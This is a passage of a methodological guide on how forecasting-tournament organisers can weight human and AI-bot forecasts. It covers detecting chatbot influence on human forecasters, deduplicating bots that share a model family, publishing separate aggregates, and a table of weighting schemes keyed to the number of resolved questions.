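Bots should make their predictions without seeing the crowd's forecast. For questions based on prediction markets, the organiser should also search the bots' written reasoning for odds quoted from news articles.

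Asking people which model they used, whether they saw its probability, and whether they changed their own forecast helps reveal AI influence that the membership list doesn't show. If the human average already contains 14% of a chatbot's answer, adding a 20% AI share makes the result 31% AI. If people moved halfway towards the chatbot, the same share would make it 60%. An organiser who learns this can reduce the official AI share. Self-reports may be inaccurate, particularly if participants expect a penalty, so the answers should not affect prizes.

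Bot builders should disclose their base models, their search tools and whether they extremize. The organiser can then limit duplicates and average the forecasts within each model family. Xu and colleagues report that sampling a model repeatedly offers little diversity, so several runs of one bot should count as one entry.

The organiser should publish the human-only and AI-only aggregates alongside the hybrid. If people average 30% and bots average 60%, giving the bots 20% of the weight produces a hybrid forecast of 36%. Readers who see only that figure can't tell this case from one where both groups forecast 36%. Publishing all three also lets readers apply their own weights and compare the aggregates once questions resolve. The organiser should also publish the weighting rule before the outcomes are known, so that nobody can choose it to suit the results.

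### Choosing a scheme by the number of resolved questions

The right scheme depends mainly on how many resolved questions both people and bots have answered. The boundaries in the table are approximate and apply only if the resolved questions resemble the new ones.

| Resolved questions | Weights between people and AI | Weights within the AI group |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed AI share of a fifth to a third | Equal weights for model families |
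| Up to a few hundred | Estimated share, shrunk towards the fixed one | Equal weights for families, without bots that are clearly worse |
| Many hundreds or more | Estimated share, with regular checks | Learned weights for a few bots |

An organiser with no resolved questions can still use results from other subjects to set the bots' share of the total weight between a tenth and a third. A share nearer a third makes sense if the panel is small or the bots have been as accurate as similar people on other subjects. A tenth is safer if most of the panel already consults the same models.

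Results from a few dozen questions can reveal a very bad bot, but they can't show whether AI should have 20% or 40% of the weight. Organisers who ask about AI policy will probably have only that many results for several years, so they should not change AI's share after a few striking successes or failures.

With many hundreds of questions, estimated weights can begin to reflect real differences between groups and subjects. The organiser should fit them to older questions, test them against the fixed share on newer ones, and use them only if they do better. When a company replaces the model behind a bot, some of the old results no longer apply, and the weights should move back towards the default until new results arrive.
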